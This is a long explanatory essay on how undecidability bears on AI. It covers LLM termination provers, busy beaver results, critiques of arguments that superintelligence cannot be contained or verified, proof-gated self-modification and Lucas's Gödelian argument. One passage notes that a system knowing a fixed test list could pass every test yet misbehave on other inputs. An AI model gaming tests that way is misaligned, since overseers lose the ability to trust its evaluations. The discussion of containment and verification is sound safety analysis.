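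Medley and Manolios criticise the experiment for this reason in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (2026), and also because the programs are public and the models may have memorised the answers. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely. They hand-labelled 40 short non-terminating programs with the exact condition on the inputs that makes each one run for ever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude gave the correct condition 87 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 77 per cent on 40 harder programs involving products and squares. Nobody had published these conditions, so the models must have worked them out, though they could still have remembered the simple verdicts used in the main test.

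Every model's score fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly said would terminate averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly said would. Length may not be the cause, because longer programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on groups of simple programs involving loops, arrays or recursion, but failed on 15 per cent of a group of programs that run several threads at once.

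### Letting a model guess and a checker verify

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other four models from 2025. Several teams have since combined language models with formal checking, so that a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a wrong verdict. Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, prompts a model to add code to a program. The added code calculates a ranking function and asserts that its value falls on every pass through the loop. RAINFALL first checks that the model hasn't changed the original program, since it could otherwise appear to prove termination by altering the loop. It then checks that the assertions are complete and always hold. If a check fails, RAINFALL prompts the model to try again and includes the reason for the failure, such as values for which the ranking function doesn't fall.

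Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 C programs, all of which terminate. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it proved termination for 333 of them, or 93 per cent. That was 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of SV-COMP in 2026, and the two tools together proved termination for 346. With the newer GPT-5.5, RAINFALL proved termination for more programs in less time. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes a similar system, which uses a language model to suggest an upper limit on how many times a loop can run. It proved termination for 152 of 171 programs.

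Medley and Manolios used two open-weight models with ACL2s, a program that checks formal proofs and has its own termination analysis. One of their harder examples, rewritten as a loop, is:

```
while 0 < a and a < b:
    a = 3 * a
    b = 2 * b
```

Both numbers grow, but b/a shrinks by a third on each pass. The model gpt-oss-120b found a working ranking function, 3b/a rounded down, in two of twenty attempts. Starting from a = 1 and b = 10, the function takes the values 30, 20, 13, 8, 5 and 3 before the loop ends.

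To guard against memorisation, Medley and Manolios also made new problems by joining two known functions, with a switch to choose between them. Adding the two ranking functions gives one for the combined program. gpt-oss-120b often failed on combinations of functions that it could handle separately, and explaining this method in the prompt didn't help much. ACL2s is good at splitting a program into its loops, so the researchers had it do that and asked the model about each loop separately. This solved 39 per cent more of the combined problems than the best model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s's own analysis.

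Models may also help with programs that don't terminate. In a preliminary experiment, Medley and Manolios found that GPT-5 could produce a witness for a problem that no entrant in a 2025 termination competition had solved.

### Busy beavers and the edge of what anyone has proved

Busy beaver research tests how far people can settle the halting problem by working through every program of a given size. The programs are Turing machines with n states and two tape symbols. For each state and symbol, a machine has an instruction for what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or to halt. Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver number BB(n) in 1962. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes it as the largest number of steps taken by any such machine that halts when started on a blank tape.

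Anyone who knows BB(n) can decide whether a given n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. So no program can compute BB(n) for every n, but people can still prove individual values.

A five-state machine has ten instructions. Each instruction either halts or picks one of two symbols, two directions and five states, so there are 21¹⁰ machines, or about 17 trillion. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge completed a proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870, and the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, checked every step. The proof settled whether each five-state machine halts, though some machines needed individual proofs. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that a leading computer science conference accepted the paper on this proof, and that in February 2026 researchers greatly reduced the number of undecided six-state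 machines.

Language models can now do some of this work. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Rocq proof for four-state machines without human help beyond the prompt. But people had already divided the proof into lemmas, which is a large part of the work.

Machines with more states can express famous unsolved problems. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Leng (2024) verified a 27-state machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false, and later found that 25 states are enough. Proving the value of BB(25) would therefore settle the conjecture.

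Standard set theory, known as ZF, can't settle whether some machines halt. The simplest example is a program that goes through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this program never halts, but ZF can't prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. If ZF is also 1-consistent, it can't wrongly prove that the program halts either. Adding the axiom of choice, as mathematicians usually do, doesn't change which machines ZF can prove never halt.

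Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit example of such a machine, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smaller machines found since. By August 2025 the smallest had 432 states. Four new machines followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, and the last, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states. Language models helped to formalise the last three.

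ZF also can't prove the value of BB(215). If it could, it could prove that Reshetnikov's machine is still running after that many steps and so never halts, which would prove ZF's own consistency. The smallest n for which ZF can't prove the value of BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Scott Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20.

Anyone who believes ZF is consistent can still be sure that the 215-state machine runs forever, and adding ZF's consistency as an axiom makes this provable.

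### A method that works for almost all machines

Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that a program can decide halting for almost all Turing machines of one kind. The tape of these machines has a left end, where the machine starts, and continues forever to the right. A machine that tries to move left from the first cell falls off the tape, which ends the run.

Suppose someone picks a machine at random from all those with n states. Half of these machines move left on the first step and fall off the left end of the tape. As long as a machine keeps entering new states, each step uses a new instruction, which is equally likely to move it left or right, so the machine follows a random walk. Such a walk eventually falls off the left end with probability one, and only about 8 per cent of walks last for 100 steps. A machine with a huge number of states will usually fall off before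 it enters any state twice.

The method runs a machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state, and answers "don't know" in the last case. For a machine with n states, this takes at most n steps. The share of machines the method decides approaches 100 per cent as n grows, but with a million states it still leaves between 2 and 3 per cent undecided.

The theorem is less useful than it sounds because the machines it covers stop before repeating a state, so they never complete a loop. Nearly every program that people want to run contains loops, and the method outputs "don't know" as soon as a machine repeats a state.

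The result also depends on how one counts programs. Some programming languages ignore any text after a line that marks the end of the program. Suppose that, for such a language, a method never gave a false answer and covered a share of all texts that approached 100 per cent as the texts got longer. If the alphabet has 50 characters, any given 100-character program that ends with this line starts one in 50¹⁰⁰ of the texts at every greater length. Because this share doesn't shrink, at some length the method would have to answer about a text that starts with the program.

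That text does exactly what the program does. So one could find out whether any given program halts by adding more and more meaningless text to its end until the method gives a result. This would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists for these languages. With Turing machines, each added state also increases the number of choices for every existing instruction, so the share of machines that behave like a given one can shrink towards zero.

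### Benchmarks and universal deciders

A perfect score on all 2,328 competition programs would not be a step towards a universal decider. A program that stored the 2,328 correct answers in a list would get the same score but could not decide any other program. A language model whose settings and random numbers are fixed is also a program, so there is a version of CONTRARY on which it must be wrong or answer "unknown". That version would have to contain the whole model, and nothing like it appears in the competition.

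The way researchers choose benchmark programs also makes high scores easier to achieve. To mark an answer right or wrong, they must already know whether the program terminates. They can't include a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, because nobody knows whether it halts. Programmers also usually have a reason to expect their loops to end, and a checker can often turn that reason into a ranking function.

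Sultan and colleagues note that language models do worse than specialised software on some decidable problems, such as planning puzzles, yet nearly match it on termination. They suggest this is partly because the termination programs are closer to naturally occurring code, while many of the planning puzzles are artificial. Undecidability means that no single method can settle every case, but a typical case need not be hard.

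A benchmark score can indicate how often a tool will be right about similar programs. The programs may have to be quite similar, though, since gpt-oss-120b often failed when Medley and Manolios merely joined two functions that it could handle separately. If a checker has verified a ranking function for a program, that proves the program terminates, regardless of the tool's score on other programs.

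## Judging claims that undecidability rules out safe or reliable AI

Developers of powerful AI systems would like to prove that a system will not harm anyone, just as termination checkers prove that a program stops. Some researchers argue that computability theory makes such a proof impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person.

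### From halting to harm

Suppose that somebody has written HARM(R, D), which always finishes and correctly answers whether program R harms humans when it runs on data D. For any program T and input I, anybody could then write this:

```
HALTHARM(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that T is sealed off from the world and can't hurt anyone while it runs. HALTHARM therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. HARM could then solve the halting problem, so HARM cannot exist.

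This proof is correct, and it rules out a universal decider for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but that conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Keeping a machine switched off stops it from doing harm, which is containment in the ordinary sense, but this strategy fails their definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

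They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its data, the state of the world, may include any program. These assumptions are meant to answer the objection that developers need to check only their own system. If a single machine runs whatever program it finds in its data, predicting whether it does harm on all possible data is as hard as the halting problem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge research centre CSER, answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. It also points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, developers can often prove something about a particular program.

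Some facts about an AI's behaviour may be easy to prove even if developers let it run arbitrary programs. For example, a server could run any program a customer sends, cut the output to 100 characters and display it on a screen. No method can predict, for every program, what the screen will show, but anyone who reads the server's code can see that it will never show more than 100 characters.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Some questions about such a system may well be undecidable, but that doesn't make it undecidable whether the system will ever take a particular harmful action.

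Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification (proving that a program meets an exact specification) can help with a superintelligence. They say it works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the whole world as its input. But engineers have formally verified an operating system, as CSER notes, and an operating system also has to handle a vast range of inputs.

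Writing the specification is a bigger difficulty, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. "Never shows more than 100 characters" is easy to state exactly, but "never harms a human" requires a definition of harm and a model of how the machine's actions affect people. The proof avoids this difficulty by treating "harm humans" as a single instruction.

The 2021 paper allows for approximate solutions, which would at best leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, and concedes that undecidability does not prevent us from settling cases of a fixed size. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), contained neither statement. Both versions illustrate the difficulty with about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had proved to run forever. The bbchallenge proof has since settled all of them.

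### Verifiers that may decline

*We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the 2021 paper, quotes co-author Iyad Rahwan as saying that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". But an algorithm that sometimes fails to answer can still be useful if its users set a deadline and treat no answer by then as a refusal. If it also never approves a harmful program, it is a sound verifier.

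Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs, 990 of them safe. A verifier approves 600, all safe, and declines the other 400, of which 390 are safe and 10 are harmful. Declining a program means only that the verifier found no proof of safety, so it has made no mistakes. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that, across all possible programs, approves every safe one and no others. It doesn't prevent a better verifier from approving 900, or even all 990, of the safe programs in this set.

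The errors that Alfonseca and colleagues mention can therefore all be cases where the verifier declines to approve a safe program, so it need never approve a harmful one. Such errors may be expensive for the programs' developers, but they do not put anyone in danger.

We can construct one of the safe programs that a given verifier must decline. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a version of CONTRARY that fools any supposed universal verifier. In its simplest form, it is:

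```
SPITE:
    if VERIFY(my own source) = approve:
        do something harmful
    else:
        stop
```

SPITE does harm if VERIFY approves it and stops harmlessly if VERIFY declines it. A sound verifier never approves a harmful program, so it declines SPITE, even though SPITE is then safe. Nobody needs SPITE, so declining it rules out no useful program.

Whether a sound verifier is useful depends on how often it approves what people want to use. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate about how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The certificate is sound for all texts but applies only when a certain inequality holds. The inequality held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries. The researchers had to measure this difference because no theorem about undecidability would have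 predicted it.

### What a forced stop settles

Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to alignment, which they define as an AI system doing what its designers intended. They assume there is a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The theorem then implies that no program can tell, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs.

Unlike Alfonseca and colleagues, they do not conclude that a safety guarantee is impossible. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, if two functions always return a number between 0 and 1, applying one to the other's output also gives a number between 0 and 1. They also recommend forcing every system to halt, because the judge can't assess an output if the system never produces it.

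Language models already work partly in this way. A model normally stops writing when it produces a special end token, but it isn't guaranteed to produce one, so the software also sets a maximum length. An agent that runs the model repeatedly also needs a limit on the number of runs.

Forcing a system to stop guarantees that it halts, but not that it is safe. A program limited to 1,000 steps could delete all your files in its first step. In the 2024 preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee that a system is aligned.

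Even the claim that halting makes alignment decidable requires a further condition. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, had already shown that safety can be undecidable for programs that are certain to halt. Take any program B, with its input fixed, and write:

```
A(z):
    run B for as many steps as z has characters
    if B has stopped:
        do something forbidden
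    else:
        stop
```

A stops on every input z, in time roughly proportional to the length of z. If B halts after a million steps, any input of at least a million characters makes A take the forbidden action. If B never halts, A never takes that action, whatever the input. So a method that could tell, for every program like A, whether some input triggers the forbidden action would solve the halting problem.

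The difficulty disappears if the limit is the same for every input. A program that runs for at most 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 characters, so anyone with enough time could test every input that makes a difference. But there may be too many to test in practice. Melo and colleagues calculate that a system with an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs, which is about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ for a text of 100 characters at 8 bits each.

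They therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the software replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. The judge has then accepted every output that leaves the system, and nobody has to predict what the system will do.

This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that looks at outputs one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across them. For example, a judge that approves any payment below $1,000 would let an agent spend nearly $500,000 in 500 payments. To prevent this, the judge would need a record of earlier payments.

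### The cost of checking a finite machine

Like the halting theorem, these proofs do not apply to a physical computer, which has finitely many states, but checking every state is still impossible in practice. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion billion states per second, checking them all would take about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has nearly 70 billion bits.

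Melo and colleagues say that checking a finite computer would require a much larger one, and checking that one would require a larger one still. But the checker needs only about twice as much memory, although it may need an impractical amount of time. Suppose a machine has 300 bits of memory and receives no new input. A checker can use 300 bits to simulate it, another 300 to count the steps, and a little extra for its own work. If the machine has done nothing harmful after 2³⁰⁰ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never do anything harmful.

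Deciding whether a program with a given amount of memory ever reaches a bad state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory limited to a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method works in every case, though nobody has proved it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses this difficulty to extend the impossibility claim to finite machines. He argues that no verifier can be sound, complete (approving every safe system) and fast at once. If there are no fast methods for PSPACE-complete problems, he is right about verifiers that must handle every case. But it doesn't follow that the hardest cases need exponential time, as he claims. The assumption rules out only methods whose time grows as a fixed power of the problem's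 size n, so a method could still take n^(log n) time, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

The verifier that approved 600 programs is consistent with this result, because it can be sound and fast without approving every safe program. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the result concerns the worst case and that not every specification is hard to check.

A short argument can cover an enormous number of states. For example, suppose a 300-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at each step, and returns to 0 when it runs out of room. Running it through all its values would take 2²⁹⁹ steps. But its last binary digit starts as 0 and adding 2 never changes that digit, so the counter never shows an odd number. Programmers call a fact an invariant if it is true at the start and every step preserves it.

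Invariants are much harder to find for a large neural network, because its weights come from training and nobody chose them for reasons that a proof could use. This is a serious obstacle to certifying current AI systems, but it is separate from undecidability.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that undecidability returns when we consider all finite machines together. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as five people and a list of who trusts whom. We can check whether "somebody trusts everybody" is true of these five people by going through the list.

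First-order logic can express claims about "every" object or "some" object. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

The proof represents a program's run as a structure, a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell, ending when the program halts. For any program, we can write a sentence that describes a complete table of its run. If the program halts, the table is finite, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. Otherwise, it is true in none. A method for deciding whether the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

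The structures in the theorem are all finite but can be arbitrarily large, so a search for one in which a given sentence is false may never end.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, but concedes that safety is decidable for any single fixed structure, although the check may take too long. A developer's system runs on particular computers, and even if the developer knows only an upper limit on a computer's memory, the number of possible structures is finite.

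Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't rule out proving individual claims about every finite structure. For example, every finite queue with someone in it has a person at the front. If you start with anyone and keep moving to the next person ahead, you must eventually reach the front, because the number of people is finite. This proof covers queues of every finite size, although the claim can fail for an infinite queue.

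According to Gumbau Mezquita, an AI system needs a guarantee for all finite structures because it might modify itself into any of them. His claim about finite machines therefore depends on his argument about self-modification.

### Systems that modify themselves

He represents self-modification by a function Φ, which takes a program and returns its next version. He then considers whether the two versions have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). Under certain conditions on Φ, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

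One condition is that if two programs compute the same thing, their next versions must also compute the same thing. A system that reads and edits its own source code might not meet this condition, because programs that compute the same thing can have very different source code. Another condition is that Φ must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system stops changing what it computes. This is the same mistake as in Lloyd's argument about deciders, because the lack of a general method does not show that every particular case is beyond proof. A system that adopts only changes proved safe is a counterexample:

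```
GATE:
    repeat:
        get a new version and a proof from the current version
        if CHECK(new version, proof) = valid:
            switch to the new version
```

If the initial version is safe, CHECK accepts only correct proofs of safety, and no version can alter or bypass GATE, then every version that GATE adopts is safe, even if the changes never stop. CHECK only has to determine whether the text it receives is a valid proof, which is a mechanical task. It does not have to decide whether every possible program is safe.

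The undecidability result does not apply to GATE, because GATE never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita similarly accepts that his theorem "simply does not apply" to systems that permit only a fixed set of changes, though such systems lose some capacity for self-improvement.

He could reply that a system behind GATE is no longer general, because he defines general intelligence partly by unrestricted self-modification. But people can't rewrite their brains at will, and we usually count human intelligence as general. Under his definition, the theorem implies little about how capable a verified system could be.

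GATE still has serious drawbacks. Like a Gödel machine, it rejects every change that comes without a proof, including safe changes that CHECK's axioms can't prove safe. Somebody must also write an exact definition of safety. Replacing CHECK with a checker that uses the same axioms would run into the Löbian obstacle, but the system can keep CHECK unchanged while the programs it approves become more capable.

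Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. He says a weaker supervisor could observe only part of the system's behaviour, so the supervisor would have to be at least as capable as the system and would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But CHECK reads a proof about all the behaviour, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In the experiments on termination, a small program could verify a ranking function that a language model needed many attempts to find.

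His argument is stronger against supervisors that only run tests. If a verifier uses a finite list of inputs fixed in advance, a system that has the list can pass every test and still behave badly on all other inputs. The same can happen after each modification, even if the verifier keeps adding tests.

Choosing the tests at random makes this kind of cheating harder. If a system misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs and the tester tries 500 random inputs, the chance of missing every failure is about 0.7 per cent. But if it misbehaves on one input in a million, 500 random tests will almost certainly find no failures. Developers rely heavily on tests to evaluate current AI systems, so this limit matters to them more than Rice's theorem does. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that whether a particular system ever fails in this way is an empirical question.

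### Whether the halting problem prevents moral judgement

Englert and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that a robot cannot always make the morally right choice. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its complete source code. A robot must detain her if the software would ever send a train towards workers on a closed track, and release her otherwise. There is one right choice, the robot has all the information it needs, and nothing happens by chance. But no robot can choose correctly for every piece of software she might deliver.

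Her promise that the software always finishes quickly doesn't help, for the same reason that programs like A remain hard to check. Englert and colleagues are careful not to claim that a human guard would do better.

The example shows that no robot can judge every program correctly. This is a limit on analysing programs, and it affects morality only because a moral choice here depends on the analysis. The robot may still be able to judge the software the engineer delivers. For example, if the software contains no instruction that could move the switch towards the closed track, the robot can see this and release her.

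The argument also assumes that moral behaviour requires always making the right choice. Another example in the same paper suggests why this standard is too strict. Someone shoots a villain who is trying to switch a trolley towards a group of workers. The shooter doesn't know that the switch has rusted and will not move. The shot was unnecessary, but we wouldn't conclude that the shooter is incapable of moral judgement. A robot that examined the engineer's software carefully and still made a mistake might deserve the same leniency.

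Englert and colleagues recommend that producers of intelligent machines be required to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. If the engineer supplied such a proof, the robot could release her without analysing the software itself. It might still detain an innocent engineer who could not find a proof.

They also worry that a government might excuse an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon as a "provably unavoidable" error. Their theorem would not justify this excuse, because it shows only that every such weapon would make the wrong choice, or no choice, in some possible case. It does not show that nobody could have prevented that particular killing.

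A military drone might be unable to tell if its reasoning about whether to fire will ever finish, but designers can give it a deadline and make it hold fire if it has not decided by then. Some people take this problem to show that machines can't reason morally as humans do, but people also have to act before they have considered everything. The designers have to make a moral decision when they choose the deadline and the default action.

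### Whether language models must make mistakes

Language models sometimes output falsehoods as if they were facts, which researchers call hallucination. A diagonal argument seems to show that hallucination is inevitable. Suppose a program can list all language models in order, each model answers every question, and the questions are numbered too. Now suppose the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every later question.

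The argument validly shows that, for any such list of models, there is a possible set of correct answers that none of them would give. But it does this by defining the correct answers to contradict the models. In the real world, the correct answer to a question like "What is the capital of France?" doesn't depend on what any model outputs.

One version of the argument uses real facts about which programs halt. No model can correctly answer whether a program halts for every program, but a model could avoid false answers by saying "I don't know". A program that looked up capital cities in an accurate table and replied "I don't know" to every other question would never hallucinate, although it would be far less useful than a language model. Under the diagonal argument, such replies are errors only if every question must get a definite answer.

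Real models also have a maximum prompt length, so they can receive only finitely many prompts. If each prompt has a correct answer, a table of the correct answers exists in principle, although it would be too large to build. The claim that every model must make infinitely many errors therefore applies only to models that accept prompts of unlimited length.

A model that must answer every question about every program will inevitably make mistakes, but we can't infer from this how often a model will be wrong about the questions people usually ask. Undecidability does not explain why a model invents a date of birth that it could have found in a reference book.

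## Lucas's argument that no machine equals a human mind

By Gödel's theorem, any consistent machine that proves sentences of arithmetic leaves some true ones unproved. If a person can always see that these sentences are true, no machine equals a human mind. This would refute mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine can do or prove whatever a human mind can. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave this argument its best-known form in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later revived it. Turing had already described and answered an objection of this kind in 1947.

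### Turing's plea for fair play

*The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) reprints a lecture that Turing gave in February 1947 about a computer he was designing. Near the end, Turing imagines an objector who points out that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built for this task must sometimes fail to answer. The objector expects that a mathematician, by looking for new methods of proof, would eventually reach a decision about any formula.

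Turing asks for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and we let them try again, so we could also let a machine occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. He writes that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorems concern machines that never make mistakes, and they don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it sometimes makes them.

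The machine still can't sort every formula correctly if it is allowed to make mistakes. But nobody has shown that the mathematician can, so the objection doesn't establish a difference between them.

Turing (1950) returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He answered that the theorems establish limits for any particular machine, but the objectors state without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that a person who finds a question that one machine cannot answer correctly has beaten only that machine, and another machine might know the answer.

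The same paper distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a fault, such as a broken wire. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine works exactly as designed and still outputs something false. A machine that generalises from evidence will sometimes make errors of conclusion, as people do.

### The argument in steps

By a machine, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, means something with a fixed, finite stock of initial assumptions and kinds of operation. It may choose at random between operations, but only if none of them could lead to inconsistency. His argument runs as follows:

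1. Suppose a mechanist, someone who accepts mechanism, claims that machine M is an adequate model of the mind. Minds can state truths of arithmetic, so M must be able to do so too.
2. We can write M's initial assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules of inference. The sentences that M can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system S.
3. If S is consistent, it doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G, which amounts to "S does not prove this sentence". M therefore never produces G as true.
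4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that M can't, so M is not an adequate model of it.
6. The same reasoning applies to any other machine the mechanist proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compares this to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a machine. The comparison lets him answer Turing's remark about beating only one machine. Mechanists claim that some machine matches the mind, so Lucas can refute them by finding, for each machine, something the mind can do that the machine can't, even if it is a different thing each time. In the same way, we can show there is no largest whole number by finding a larger one for each number, without finding one larger than all of them. In a reply to the mathematician I. J. Good, Lucas describes the mind as "not effortlessly superior, but incontrovertibly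 unequal".

Turing's short answer is more damaging, because step 4 requires a person to see the truth of G for *every* machine a mechanist might name, and Lucas has to give some reason to believe that a person can.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a paper he read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) remarks that his critics disagree widely about where his argument fails, and that this has increasingly persuaded him he was not entirely wrong. But an argument can fail in several places. Hilary Putnam, David Lewis and Paul Benacerraf each raised an objection that defeats Lucas's argument as a proof, and Turing's point about machines that make mistakes also defeats it. Some other well-known replies only weaken it.

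### Adding the missing sentence

A mechanist might try to repair the machine by adding its Gödel sentence as an axiom. For example, let P0 be Peano arithmetic. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that P0 is consistent, so we can add that statement instead.

| System | Axioms | A truth it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Peano arithmetic | P0 is consistent |
| P1 | P0 and "P0 is consistent" | P1 is consistent |
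| P2 | P1 and "P1 is consistent" | P2 is consistent |

P1 proves in one line the sentence that P0 couldn't prove, but it has an unprovable sentence of its own. Writing down the next axiom is mechanical, so the mechanist can build a machine that keeps doing it. Lucas calls the added part a "Gödelizing operator". The machine then has every axiom in this infinite series. A program can still recognise these axioms, so Gödel's theorem still applies, and the enlarged system can't prove its own consistency either.

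Mathematicians label this stage ω, the first number after all the whole numbers, and the next stage ω + 1. Such numbers are called ordinals, and they continue without end. Hofstadter objects that the mind may run out of ways to continue, because Church and Kleene proved that no program can name all the ordinals. Lucas answers that only the mechanist needs names for higher and higher stages, since the mind only has to go one step beyond whatever system the mechanist offers.

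Lucas is right that repeated extension never gives the mechanist a system without an unprovable sentence. But a machine can also take the next step. A machine that uses P1 can prove what a P0 machine can't, and nobody concludes that the P1 machine has a mind. Judson Webb, whom Lucas quotes in the 1990 paper, argues that if Lucas has an effective method for stumping any machine, some machine can use the same method. This program is enough:

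```
OUTDO(S):
    assert "S is consistent"
```

Given a consistent system S that meets the other conditions of Gödel's theorem, OUTDO outputs a true statement that S can't prove. Its weakness is that it also labels inconsistent systems consistent.

It is hard to tell when a system's consistency statement can be added to it without causing a contradiction. Suppose that someone adds to P0 the false axiom "P0 is inconsistent", and call the result Q. If P0 is consistent, so is Q, because P0 can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the new axiom. The sentence "Q is consistent" is therefore true. But adding it to Q produces a contradiction, because Q contains all of P0 and so can prove from "P0 is inconsistent" that Q is inconsistent too. Anyone who then asserts that the enlarged system is consistent is wrong.

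Starting from P0 avoids this if all of P0's theorems are true, as nearly all mathematicians believe. That belief justifies the extensions, but a machine with the same assumption as an axiom could make them too. So repeated extension gives a mind no advantage over machines in general, unless the mind can also recognise safe systems that no single machine could. Lucas would have to show separately that it can.

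### Putnam's missing premise

Putnam objected to step 4 in conversation with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. S also proves this conditional, so the person has not yet proved anything that the machine cannot. To assert G itself, the person must also know that S is consistent.

Sometimes nobody knows whether the machine's system is consistent. Suppose the system is Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, which Peano arithmetic can confirm by calculation, so the system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Anyone who could see that this machine's Gödel sentence is true could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for centuries.

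Lucas answers that the mechanist has to supply the missing premise by first vouching for the machine's consistency. An inconsistent machine could prove anything, so it would be a poor model of a mind. Lucas suggests asking the mechanist whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent. If it wouldn't, there is at least one sentence it can't prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

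This reasoning is valid, but the person has been given information that the machine hasn't. Suppose that M is an exact model of a mathematician called Anna, and the mechanist tells her that M will never affirm G. Anna believes him and concludes that G is true. If he tells M the same thing and M accepts it as Anna did, M will reach the same conclusion. Lucas would say that M is now a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence. But Anna has also accepted a new assumption, so her exact model is now the updated M, not the original. Nothing in the example shows that she can see that the updated M's Gödel sentence is true.

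In his 1961 paper, Lucas denies that the two cases are alike. He writes that a machine can't take its own performance into account without gaining a new part, whereas a conscious mind can reflect on itself and is already complete. He admits that this argument is making his thesis "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". But if the difference comes from his concept of a mind, Gödel's theorem hasn't proved it.

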